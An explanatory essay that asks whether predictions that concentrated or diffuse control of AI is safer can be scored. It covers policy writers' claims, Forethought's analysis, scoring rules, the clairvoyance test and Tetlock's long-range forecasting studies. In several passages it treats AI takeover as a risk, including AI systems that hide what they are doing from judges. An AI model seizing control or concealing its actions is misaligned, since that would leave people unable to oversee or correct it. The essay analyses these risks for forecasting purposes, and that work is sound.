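# How well confident predictions about the effects of AI power concentration can be evaluated

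## What do people predict about concentrated and diffuse control of AI?

Writers on AI policy disagree about how many actors should control the most capable AI systems. Under concentrated control, one or a few actors (firms, states or a joint project) hold those systems and decide what happens with them. Under diffuse control, many independent actors hold systems close to the most capable ones. The dispute is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, and superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. Each side predicts that choosing its preferred arrangement would be safer. Forecasting research has methods for checking predictions, but how well they apply here depends on what people have claimed and how confident they are.

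### Claims for concentrated control

Proposals to concentrate control of AI range from government limits on which models a company may release to a single national project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, in a report quoted by *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The same year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He added, "No startup can handle superintelligence." Readers can check the predicted date at the end of 2028, but the claim about startups, which is the one that bears on safety, gives no date or test.

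*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers should keep weaponizable AI away from terrorists and small pariah states by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and building safeguards into AI services. It flatly rejects a policy of no restrictions as "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy." It also opposes a single project that seeks a monopoly, arguing that satellites would spot it and rivals would sabotage it rather than wait to learn whether it led to American dominance or an AI that nobody controlled. The paper favors a standoff between a few strong states, with dangerous actors locked out. It calls this a "Multipolar Strategy," but it is still a form of concentrated control.

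Other advocates of central authority differ over who should have it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, writes that a weapon of mass destruction "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs." Nationalization would move control from several firms to one state. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks for less in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He proposes letting the government block a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, if outside testers find unacceptable risks in it. He also fears that AI could allow "a surprise seizure of power," so he wants new limits on the state as well.

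People who fear AI do not necessarily trust a single project to build it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, considered a world in which one project operates under tight international controls and all others are banned. MIRI (2025) concluded that "by far the likeliest outcome" was that everyone dies. This wording implies a high probability but gives no number. The prediction also covers only this arrangement, so it doesn't show whether many projects would do better or worse.

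### Claims for diffuse control

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, takes the opposite view with little hedging in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026): "Broad participation is how we avoid catastrophic failure." He grants that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. As a remedy, he proposes a well-funded research commons where scientists outside the big laboratories can work on frontier systems, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is to lower the risk.

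Two weeks later Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, published *All Watched Over*. Barak concludes that "no one entity should be in charge," whether a government, a careful laboratory or the AI itself. He draws much of his support from history. He notes that there were Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and that the surveillance Edward Snowden exposed did deal with terrorists, but he argues that in hindsight the lost freedom was not worth it. He states his forecast more tentatively than his conclusion, writing that centralized means "may" fail to lead to a decentralized future.

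Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a longer case for diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to spread through society at the pace of earlier general technologies such as electricity. If so, they argue, policies of nonproliferation, which limit the number of actors with powerful AI, "worsen AI risks in the long run." They concede, as other advocates of diffusion often do not, that openly releasing models could make superintelligence harder to control if it arrives, so they recommend such releases "cautiously" and with readiness to change course. In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they estimate that limits on access delay rivals by a few months at most, though they allow that the delay might help.

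The technologist Ramez Naam puts it more bluntly, calling concentration of power "the greatest risk" in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). Naam says that believing an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction would change that view, which is more than most participants offer. By this account, the disagreement depends on a belief about AI systems rather than one about governments.

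Not all supporters of diffusion distrust strong government. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 and, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, to spread power across more companies and countries. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would make a verified deal under which several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, and each side can destroy the other's new computing power if the deal collapses. Diffusion would therefore depend on very firm control by two states. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is labeled "a recommendation, not a prediction," but recommending the plan implies a prediction that it would leave the world better off than the alternatives would.

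### The causal stories

The argument for concentrating control of AI is that it would reduce racing and misuse. Developers who fear that a rival will finish first have a reason to skimp on safety, and having fewer rivals reduces that pressure. If fewer people control AI, there are also fewer who might use it to do something terrible. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and ask what such a group could do with expert help from an AI system.

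The worry about diffuse control rests on simple arithmetic. If each holder of a dangerous system independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk is 5% with one holder and about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) with ten. The calculation assumes that each holder's chance stays at 5% however many others there are, which advocates of diffusion dispute. They think a holder without rivals is more dangerous than one among ten, because nobody is strong enough to resist it or expert enough to catch it cheating.

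Their side's main fear is therefore a seizure of power, with fragility a close second. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when many applications rely on one model, they all share its flaws, and compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Concentration also leaves fewer outside researchers with deep enough access to find mistakes. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that lists the dangers of both arrangements, adds that a single powerful organization would attract ruthless people to its top posts and might tempt rival states to strike first. For a world with many powerful AI actors, it lists dangers such as persistent instability and failures of coordination, and it acknowledges that the two sets of dangers are hard to weigh against each other.

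Part of the disagreement is about whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that it often favors attackers, since a new pathogen spreads faster than a cure and old software in power grids can go unrepaired for years. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that automated searches for software flaws tend to favor defenders, who can run them on their own systems and fix what they find. But Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be resilient, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended today. The disagreement about cyberattacks therefore depends largely on how quickly weak systems get repaired, which people can observe. The disagreement about biological attacks is harder to settle. Hendrycks and colleagues stress how slowly cures arrive, while Narayanan and Kapoor stress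 the materials, equipment and practical skill that an attacker would still need.

### Forethought's analysis of a single Western project

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the most careful comparison, which also reaches the least confident answer. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how merging all Western AGI development into one project would affect racing, concentration of power and information security, which here mainly means preventing the theft of model weights.

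A merger would remove competition between Western companies, but regulation might remove much of it anyway, and some competition pushes companies toward safety, for instance when they scrutinize each other's systems. A merger could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooled computing power might lengthen it, which would leave time to pause at the dangerous moment. But the merger might also prompt China to merge its own projects, and bureaucracy might slow the American one. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would also be a more tempting target, so thieves might try earlier and harder to steal from it.

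The direction of a single project's effect seems clear to Forethought only for concentration of power. Such a project would have no Western competitor able to expose malpractice, less reason to sell its best systems to the public, and closer ties to the US government. Forethought thinks each of these raises the chance of a coup. The size of the increase depends on the project's design. Checks and balances could help, but they would be policies that a project with enormous power could later ignore.

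Forethought's best guess is that centralizing is probably net bad, but it calls this guess "very uncertain" and the overall answer "very unclear." It says the guess could be wrong if only a single project can be secure enough, if regulation cannot restrain the race between companies, or if China would not speed up much. Forethought also puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who puts that chance at 50% could accept all of its arguments about racing and coups and still favor centralizing if they thought a single project would handle misalignment better.

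Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either concentrated or diffuse control is much larger than the difference between the two. If so, a well-run single project that turned out well would be weak evidence about single projects in general, which makes such predictions harder to test.

Forethought's later note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), tentatively favors a coalition of democracies with at least a short-term monopoly on AGI. The United States would hold 52% of the votes but could not make the most serious decisions alone. The note's author is "not confident" and worries most about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. This note leans toward centralization and the earlier piece leans against it, but they do not contradict each other because they compare different options. The earlier piece compares one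 Western project with several, while the later note compares an international project with a purely American one, private enterprise or a project under the United Nations.

### How forecasters keep score

Forecasting research starts from the probability forecast, which gives the chance, from 0 to 100%, that an event will happen by a set date. The time between the forecast and that date is the forecast's horizon. The question resolves when people know the outcome and can score the forecast.

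A single forecast of 90% is hard to judge, because events that are 90% likely fail to happen one time in ten. Researchers therefore collect many forecasts and check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. An overconfident forecaster states probabilities closer to 0 or 100% than their accuracy warrants, such as giving a 90% chance to events that happen only 70% of the time.

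Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but has only repeated the base rate, which is how often an event of this kind has happened in comparable cases. These forecasts lack discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that do not. A colleague who says 50% on half the mornings and 10% on the others, and is also perfectly calibrated, is far more useful to somebody deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

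Scoring rules combine the two qualities in one number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same forecast scores −ln 0.9 = 0.105 if the event happens and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 if it does not.

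| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Log, event happens | Log, event fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The Brier and log scoring rules differ most on confident forecasts that turn out wrong. If an event doesn't happen, having forecast it at 99% instead of 90% raises the Brier score by about a fifth but doubles the log penalty, which is infinite for a forecast of 100%.

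Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has probability q and a forecaster states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. For events that happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who says 70% averages 0.21. One who exaggerates and says 90% averages 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing and answers 50% every time.

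Forecasting tournaments apply these rules on a large scale. Organizers put the same questions to many people, let them update their answers, and rank them once the questions resolve. The US intelligence community funded the best-known tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. One of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, called the top 2% of its participants "superforecasters". These are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range tournament questions. A domain expert has professional knowledge of the subject, such as virology or machine learning, but may have no forecasting record.

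### Why the claims resist scoring

Konwinski, Barak and Naam could in principle each add a percentage to their claims, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the number would mean little. They argue that sound probabilities come either from a class of similar past events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, they say, so people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to be wary of building policy on such figures, but a weaker reason not to write them down. A scoring rule can be applied to any probability once the outcome is known, however the probability was produced.

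The outcome is harder to supply, because the claim that AI is "safer with many holders than with few" compares two worlds, only one of which will exist. If control concentrates and no disaster follows, nobody will see what would have happened if control had been diffuse.

These predictions also take a long time to test. The AI Futures Project's plan runs to 2040 before superintelligence appears. The outcomes people fear most, such as permanent dictatorship, would take even longer to confirm, because a dictatorship that has lasted ten years could still fall. Human extinction would settle predictions about it, but nobody would be left to score them.

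The word "safer" also mixes facts with values. Forethought asks whether to prefer a world where the United States is more likely to beat China but also more likely to become a dictatorship, and no forecast can answer that. Suppose two people agree that concentrated control carries a 3% chance of AI takeover and a 10% chance of lasting dictatorship, and that diffuse control carries 6% and 2%. If one thinks takeover is ten times as bad as dictatorship and the other thinks they are equally bad, the first will judge concentrated control safer and the second will judge diffuse control safer. The two options are equally safe if takeover is about 2.7 times as bad. Both people would get the same Brier scores because their forecasts are identical, so the scores can't settle their disagreement about which arrangement is safer.

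## What must such a prediction say before it can be proved wrong?

Decision analysts, who help organizations choose under uncertainty, check the wording of a forecast with the clairvoyance test, which Ronald Howard defined in *Decision Analysis* in 1988. They imagine a clairvoyant who can look up any fact about the future but has no expertise or judgment. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it at once, without asking what the questioner meant.

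Even ordinary business questions are often too vague for a clairvoyant to answer without clarification. SmartOrg's textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) gives the example of a company's production costs in some future year. The clairvoyant would have to ask whether to adjust for inflation and whether to include depreciation and fixed expenses. "Concentrated control of AI is safer" is much vaguer. After watching the whole century, the clairvoyant would still need to know whose control, safer from what, by when and compared with what.

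Vague words for probability also make a prediction hard to prove wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. It also describes two defenses forecasters use when an expected event doesn't occur, which are that it almost happened and that it will happen eventually. Someone who predicted that diffuse control of AI would end in disaster could use both after twenty years without one, by pointing to a foiled plot or by saying that twenty years was too short. To rule out these defenses, the forecaster has to set a date and say beforehand whether near misses count.

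### Old forecasts that nobody could score

The funder Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for an answer in past forecasts. He found a few studies that had graded large collections of them, but the studies all had serious flaws. He considered grading other forecasts himself but decided the results would not be worth the effort. He then commissioned a new study, with a target of at least 400 long-range forecasts, from the researchers who had done one of the existing studies.

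Many old forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without specifying how accurate they had to be. Another from that year predicted a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet might fit, but when it met the description depends on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to compare with the measured level.

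Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. In 1967 someone predicted that about 232 million people aged 14 and over would live in the United States by 2000. The graders found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. The clairvoyance test would not have revealed this problem, because the clairvoyant can count people directly. Real judges need records, and in AI many of the records belong to private companies.

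Another problem with the commissioned study was that its graders treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast listed the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. Those antennas had been in place since 1972, so the graders marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. They graded forecasts such as "fusion power will not be a significant source of energy" in 2000 the same way, although a negative forecast doesn't predict when something will first happen. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the study. To avoid such disputes, forecasters should also specify how judges are to grade their forecasts about AI.

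The forecasters in these exercises also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody could measure their calibration. They had little reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the researchers nor the funders of even the most prominent exercises ever checked how the forecasts turned out.

Muehlhauser concluded that it is "difficult to learn much of value" from these exercises. His conclusion is about the records, so it doesn't show that forecasting ten or twenty years ahead is hopeless, or that a few famous successes prove it works. Better evidence has appeared since, including scores for some 25-year forecasts.

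### Rewriting one claim

Several things must be decided before "Concentrated control of AI is safer" can pass the clairvoyance test, starting with who counts as a controller. It could be the company that trains a model or the company that owns the chips. These are often different companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Counting only developers leaves out the chip owners' power to cut them off, while counting only owners treats cloud companies as controlling models they may have no say in. Control can be unclear even when one company owns the chips. Google, for example, divides its chips among its own AI laboratory, other internal uses and outside customers, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains.

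Control may also lie further up the supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that use of frontier models is divided among a dozen providers, while a single firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that current AI chips require. Someone who thinks power belongs to whoever can stop the supply of chips would call this concentrated no matter how many companies sell models.

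Suppose the forecaster counts developers, meaning organizations that decide how a model is trained and who may use it, and treats any that take orders from the same owner or government as one. If a state nationalized five companies but kept their names, they would count as one developer. The count would not reflect weaker forms of state control, such as the power to block releases, which Amodei wants the US government to have.

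The prediction also needs a measure of concentration. Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all actors. A single actor with 100% scores 10,000, and four equal actors score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal actors that would produce it. US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800.

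The index depends heavily on whether it is calculated by developer or by country. If seven American and three Chinese developers each have a 10% share, the index by developer is 10 × 10² = 1,000, well below the agencies' threshold. The index by country is 70² + 30² = 5,800, more than three times the threshold. Both figures are correct, so a person could cite the first to argue that control of AI is diffuse or the second to argue that it is concentrated.

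Different measures can also make the same data look more or less concentrated. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts relationships between organizations, including 740 in computing and hardware. The top tenth have about 86% of the total, which looks like an oligopoly, but the HHI is roughly 540 on the 10,000-point scale, the same as for about 18 equal actors. The paper adds that the index would probably be higher if it weighted organizations by revenue.

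A forecaster who prefers to use share of frontier computing power must say what the total includes. Epoch AI reports that five large technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but most of that power probably does not go to frontier AI (Epoch AI, *Most AI compute probably doesn’t go to frontier AI*). Shares of frontier use are more relevant but harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.25 million to 2.19 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025. If the middle estimates for the four other big developers are right, OpenAI accounted for between 22% and 33% of the five developers' combined use. The question of whether any developer had more than 30% would therefore have had no clear answer.

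Counting the developers close to the best model avoids this difficulty. A developer could count as within six months if its best model today does at least as well on an agreed set of tests as the best model in the world did six months ago. This measure is closer to what people mean by diffuse control, but it doesn't account for scale, so a laboratory that can run a few hundred copies of its model counts the same as one that can run millions. It also misses models that companies keep private. And if progress speeds up, a six-month lag will mean a much larger gap in ability than it did when the forecaster chose the number.

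Forethought suggests a different measure, effective computation, when it discusses how to stop a leading project from pulling too far ahead. The leader would have to sell its rivals models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. Effective computation is adjusted for better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Measuring the gap this way doesn't require choosing tests, but judges would need training figures that companies may not publish.

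Popularity is easier to observe, but it can mislead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) tracks downloads of open models, which anyone can obtain and run, and finds that the share going to developers outside the top group rose from 20% to more than 50%. This is diffusion among open models, and it could happen while two companies kept the most capable systems private.

The forecaster also has to specify when to count developers. Suppose judges count them in 2045, at the end of the forecast. If one group has seized power by then, it will probably control the best AI, so the judges will classify the disaster as happening under concentrated control even if it began in a world with twenty rival developers. This would bias the comparison against concentration. Counting on January 1, 2030, and recording only later disasters removes this bias, but a world that is diffuse in 2030 and concentrated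 by 2032 still counts as diffuse.

The forecaster also has to limit what counts as each outcome. Mass misuse could mean that people using AI kill at least a million others within a year. That excludes an attack that kills 900,000, as well as a thousand small attacks. A seizure of power could mean that a group unconstitutionally takes control of a major country's government and holds it for at least two years. That excludes a government that wins elections fairly and then uses AI to make losing impossible. AI takeover could mean that AI systems control most military force or most of the economy and humans cannot take it back. The clairvoyant could check that, but ordinary judges might struggle if the systems hid what they were doing.

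If a prediction's deadline is 2045, a dictatorship that begins in 2050 doesn't count, even if decisions made in 2030 caused it. A later deadline includes more of the harms people worry about, but it also delays scoring and allows more time for changes in the world to make the definitions obsolete.

The alternative is harder to specify than the deadline. A single project and a group of companies each have good and bad versions, as Forethought stresses, so a forecaster who compares a well-run single project with an average group of companies has partly assumed the answer. A forecaster could instead compare worlds where at most two developers, counting the leader, are within six months of the best model with worlds where at least six are. The forecast would then be void if there were three to five, which might be the most likely number.

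Even when a prediction describes the alternative carefully, ideology can shape what people think would happen in it. In the early 1990s the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives mostly thought it would, while liberals mostly did not. Tetlock (2015) recalled in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the answers tracked political views so closely that the question could have been an item on an ideology scale. Both groups agreed that Reagan had nearly died in the 1981 shooting, but they disagreed about what would have happened without him. Similarly, people who agree on what a world with six AI developers would look like may still disagree about what would happen in it.

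The forecaster can then add numbers. To use invented figures, the rewritten prediction might give a 6% chance that a small group seizes power by the end of 2045 if at most two developers are within six months of the best model on January 1, 2030, and a 2% chance if at least six are. A prediction should give both chances because a forecaster can be 90% sure that the first is higher than the second while thinking both are small. "I'm 90% confident that diffuse control is safer" therefore doesn't show how large the difference is.

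### What the word "safer" hides

The prediction now has a pair of probabilities for each kind of disaster. To reach a verdict on safety, we also have to judge how bad each disaster is, as the earlier example of takeover and dictatorship showed. The invented figures below add mass misuse to that example.

| Outcome by the end of 2045 | Concentrated control | Diffuse control |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 4% | 7% |
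| Seizure of power by a small group | 6% | 2% |
| Mass misuse | 2% | 5% |
| Total, all counted equally | 12 | 14 |
| Total, seizure of power counted double | 18 | 16 |

If all disasters count equally, the totals are 12 for concentrated control and 14 for diffuse control, so concentrated control looks safer. These totals can be read as the expected number of disasters in a hundred such worlds, some of which may have more than one. If a seizure of power counts double, the same forecasts give totals of 18 and 16, and diffuse control looks safer.

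The two arrangements tie when a seizure of power counts one and a half times as much as each of the other disasters, and above that diffuse control comes out ahead. Someone might also give misuse less weight, arguing that humanity can recover from a terrible attack but not from an AI takeover. Diffuse control again comes out ahead if misuse counts less than a third as much as takeover or a seizure of power.

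The weights matter here because each arrangement is better on some rows of the table and worse on others. Few participants in the debate claim that one arrangement has a lower chance of every disaster, which would make it safer under any weights and remove the need for a value judgment. The table's numbers are made up, but their mixed pattern matches the fears that each side stresses. If a forecaster publishes the separate rows instead of only the word "safer", critics can see whether they disagree with the probabilities or the weights.

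### Does precision replace the real question?

One objection is that this rewriting replaces an important question with a small one. People did not start out wanting to know how many developers would be within six months of the best model on a particular day. Tetlock, who helped create modern forecasting tournaments, concedes much of this. He said tournament questions have to be rigorously resolvable, "which means they have to be micro." Open Philanthropy's staff had the same problem with their own grants, and left most of their forecasts imprecise because the most important factors were nearly impossible, or too expensive, to state exactly.

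The objection is right when the definition leaves out how someone expects harm to come. Barak's case against central control rests partly on the freedom people lose to surveillance. A question about unconstitutional seizures of power could resolve "no" in a country that held every election on time but where nobody dared to criticize the government. Barak could fairly say that this outcome did not count against the argument.

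One way to check whether a precise question tests a broad claim is to ask the claim's advocate beforehand whether any answer would change their confidence in it. If none would, the question does not test the claim, and the advocate should propose another that does. An advocate who rejects every question and cannot name any event that would count against the claim has not made a prediction that evidence could correct.

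Writing several versions of the prediction also helps. If a forecaster gives similar probabilities whether the window is six months or twelve, and whether the deadline is 2045 or 2050, the choice between them matters little. If concentration looks safer under one reasonable definition and more dangerous under another, the original prediction contained at least two claims, and the forecaster should say which one they hold.

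A question can stay broader if human judges decide the outcome. The forecasting site Metaculus once asked whether new "low-energy nuclear reaction" technologies would prove effective before 2019. The answer depended on what counted as convincing evidence, so the question named two people to decide and three physicists to vote if they disagreed. A similar panel could rule on whether a small group had seized power without needing a definition for every possible coup. But forecasters would then have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the event. Open Philanthropy points out that forecasters must also allow for judges who are unable or unwilling to rule. Judges living under a dictatorship, for example, might be too frightened to say that it was one.

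Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept that no single question can be both easy to settle and close to what people care about. They recommend asking some questions that resolve cleanly but may not matter much, along with others that clearly matter but may never resolve cleanly. For AI, a question about the number of developers near the frontier in 2030 would be of the first kind, and one about lasting loss of freedom would be of the second. They say that claims about what a policy would have done can't be resolved objectively, however carefully they are worded.

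## How accurate are expert forecasts ten to twenty-five years ahead?

Much of the evidence on experts' political forecasts comes from one project by Philip Tetlock. For about twenty years, he asked 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics to state probabilities for future events, and he published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Most of his questions resolved within five years, but in 1988 and 1997 he also asked small groups about events up to 25 years away. By 2022, he and three colleagues could score those long-range forecasts too.

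### One to five years ahead

Typical questions in the main project were whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, and whether open war would break out in Korea. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that his main finding was that the experts were overconfident. Events they were 90% sure would happen did so about 70% of the time.

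Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that over some 28,000 predictions the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than always predicting more of the same. Formal statistical models were more accurate than any of the forecasters. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in their *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, say that experts barely outperformed informed non-experts, if at all. The experts did beat Berkeley undergraduates (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*), so general knowledge of world affairs helped up to a point.

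Accuracy depended more on how the experts reasoned than on their politics or qualifications. Tetlock, borrowing Isaiah Berlin's terms, called experts who applied one big theory to everything "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas and were less sure of themselves "foxes". Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. According to Gardner and Tetlock, hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better than it and sometimes also beat the more-of-the-same rule. Tschoegl and Armstrong say neither group beat simple rules, so any lead the foxes had over such rules was probably small.

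Hedgehogs did especially badly on the longer-range questions, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk by Tetlock (2007), *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*. A few foresaw surprises such as the civil war in Yugoslavia, but hedgehogs also predicted many dramatic events that never happened, including a global depression. One famous success is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill unless we can also count the misses. Someone who derives the whole future of AI from a single cause, such as racing between companies or the corruption of power, reasons like a hedgehog. That is a reason to discount their confidence, but their theory could still be right, because Tetlock's result is an average over many people.

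Popular accounts reduced the book to the claim that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. The journalist Lehrer wrote that the chimp "would have beaten the vast majority of professionals." Michael Gove, a British politician who campaigned to leave the European Union, cited the book as a reason to doubt the experts who disagreed with him. Tetlock rejects this reading. The book showed that experts struggled to beat informed outsiders and simple rules, a much harder test than beating chance. But he and Gardner helped spread the image by describing the average expert as "only a bit better" than the chimp.

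A poor score can also hide real knowledge, because overconfidence as large as these experts' can cancel the benefit of knowing something, as the earlier Brier example showed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues, as Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that Tetlock is harder on experts than they might deserve. The chimp also gets some help, because it picks among three sensible answers that someone else wrote.

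The experts also had little reason to try hard. Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the project had no public winners or losers and Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part. The 2005 results therefore show how experts forecast in ordinary conditions. Later tournaments with training and teamwork produced better results. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew from one year to five, but the book had no evidence on whether forecasts beyond five years were worthless.

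### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

That evidence came from a side project that Tetlock never prioritized, because few people expected to find any skill 25 years out. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, describes two camps. Radical skeptics think long-range political forecasting is impossible because tiny accidents can change the course of history. Moderate meliorists expect some subjects to be predictable and others not. The researchers wanted to know whether there was any subject people could forecast that far ahead.

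Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, with at least one verifiable test explosion as proof. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various countries' borders were to change through secession, force or negotiation. A change counted if at least one other country recognized it. The researchers later also counted changes that armies had imposed without wide recognition.

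The researchers classed people as experts if they said the subject was a large part of their professional work. By this definition, there were four nuclear experts in 1988 and eleven in 1997, along with nine experts on borders. The others were highly educated generalists.

Leaving out countries such as Iceland kept the task from being too easy. Over both years there were 42 questions about going nuclear, and after 25 years the answer to five of them was yes, a base rate of 12%. India accounts for one of the five, and Pakistan and North Korea account for two each because both groups considered them. For border changes, the base rate was 9/40, or 23%. The nine include the breakup of Sudan and Russia's seizures of land from Georgia and Ukraine.

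The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules. The no-change rule gives every event a probability of zero. It scores 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, so its average Brier score equals the base rate. The base-rate rule gives every event a probability equal to how often such events actually happened over that period. This rule has an unfair advantage because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

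| Questions and horizon | No-change rule | Base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

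On nuclear weapons, the experts' error at 25 years was about half that of the base-rate rule, and the non-experts' error was about a fifth lower than the rule's. On borders, both groups' errors at 25 years were only about a tenth lower than the rule's. Averaged over all three horizons, the experts scored 0.034 on nuclear weapons and the non-experts scored 0.057. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

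The nuclear experts were better than non-experts at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. At 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to those that did not, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. The experts' lead therefore did not come from giving every country a high probability. When they put a country's chances above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. On borders, however, the experts gave a probability of 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years, slightly less than the non-experts' 41%.

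In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured discrimination separately, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The curve plots the share of real events a decision-maker would catch against the share of non-events they would react to, at each possible threshold for acting. Someone who acted whenever the nuclear experts' five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the real cases and reacted to 4% of the others.

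The nuclear experts' AUC fell only from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, and the non-experts' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders, AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.75. An AUC of 0.75 is still much better than guessing, but it means that if we paired a case where the event happened with one where it didn't, the forecaster would rank them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. Halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

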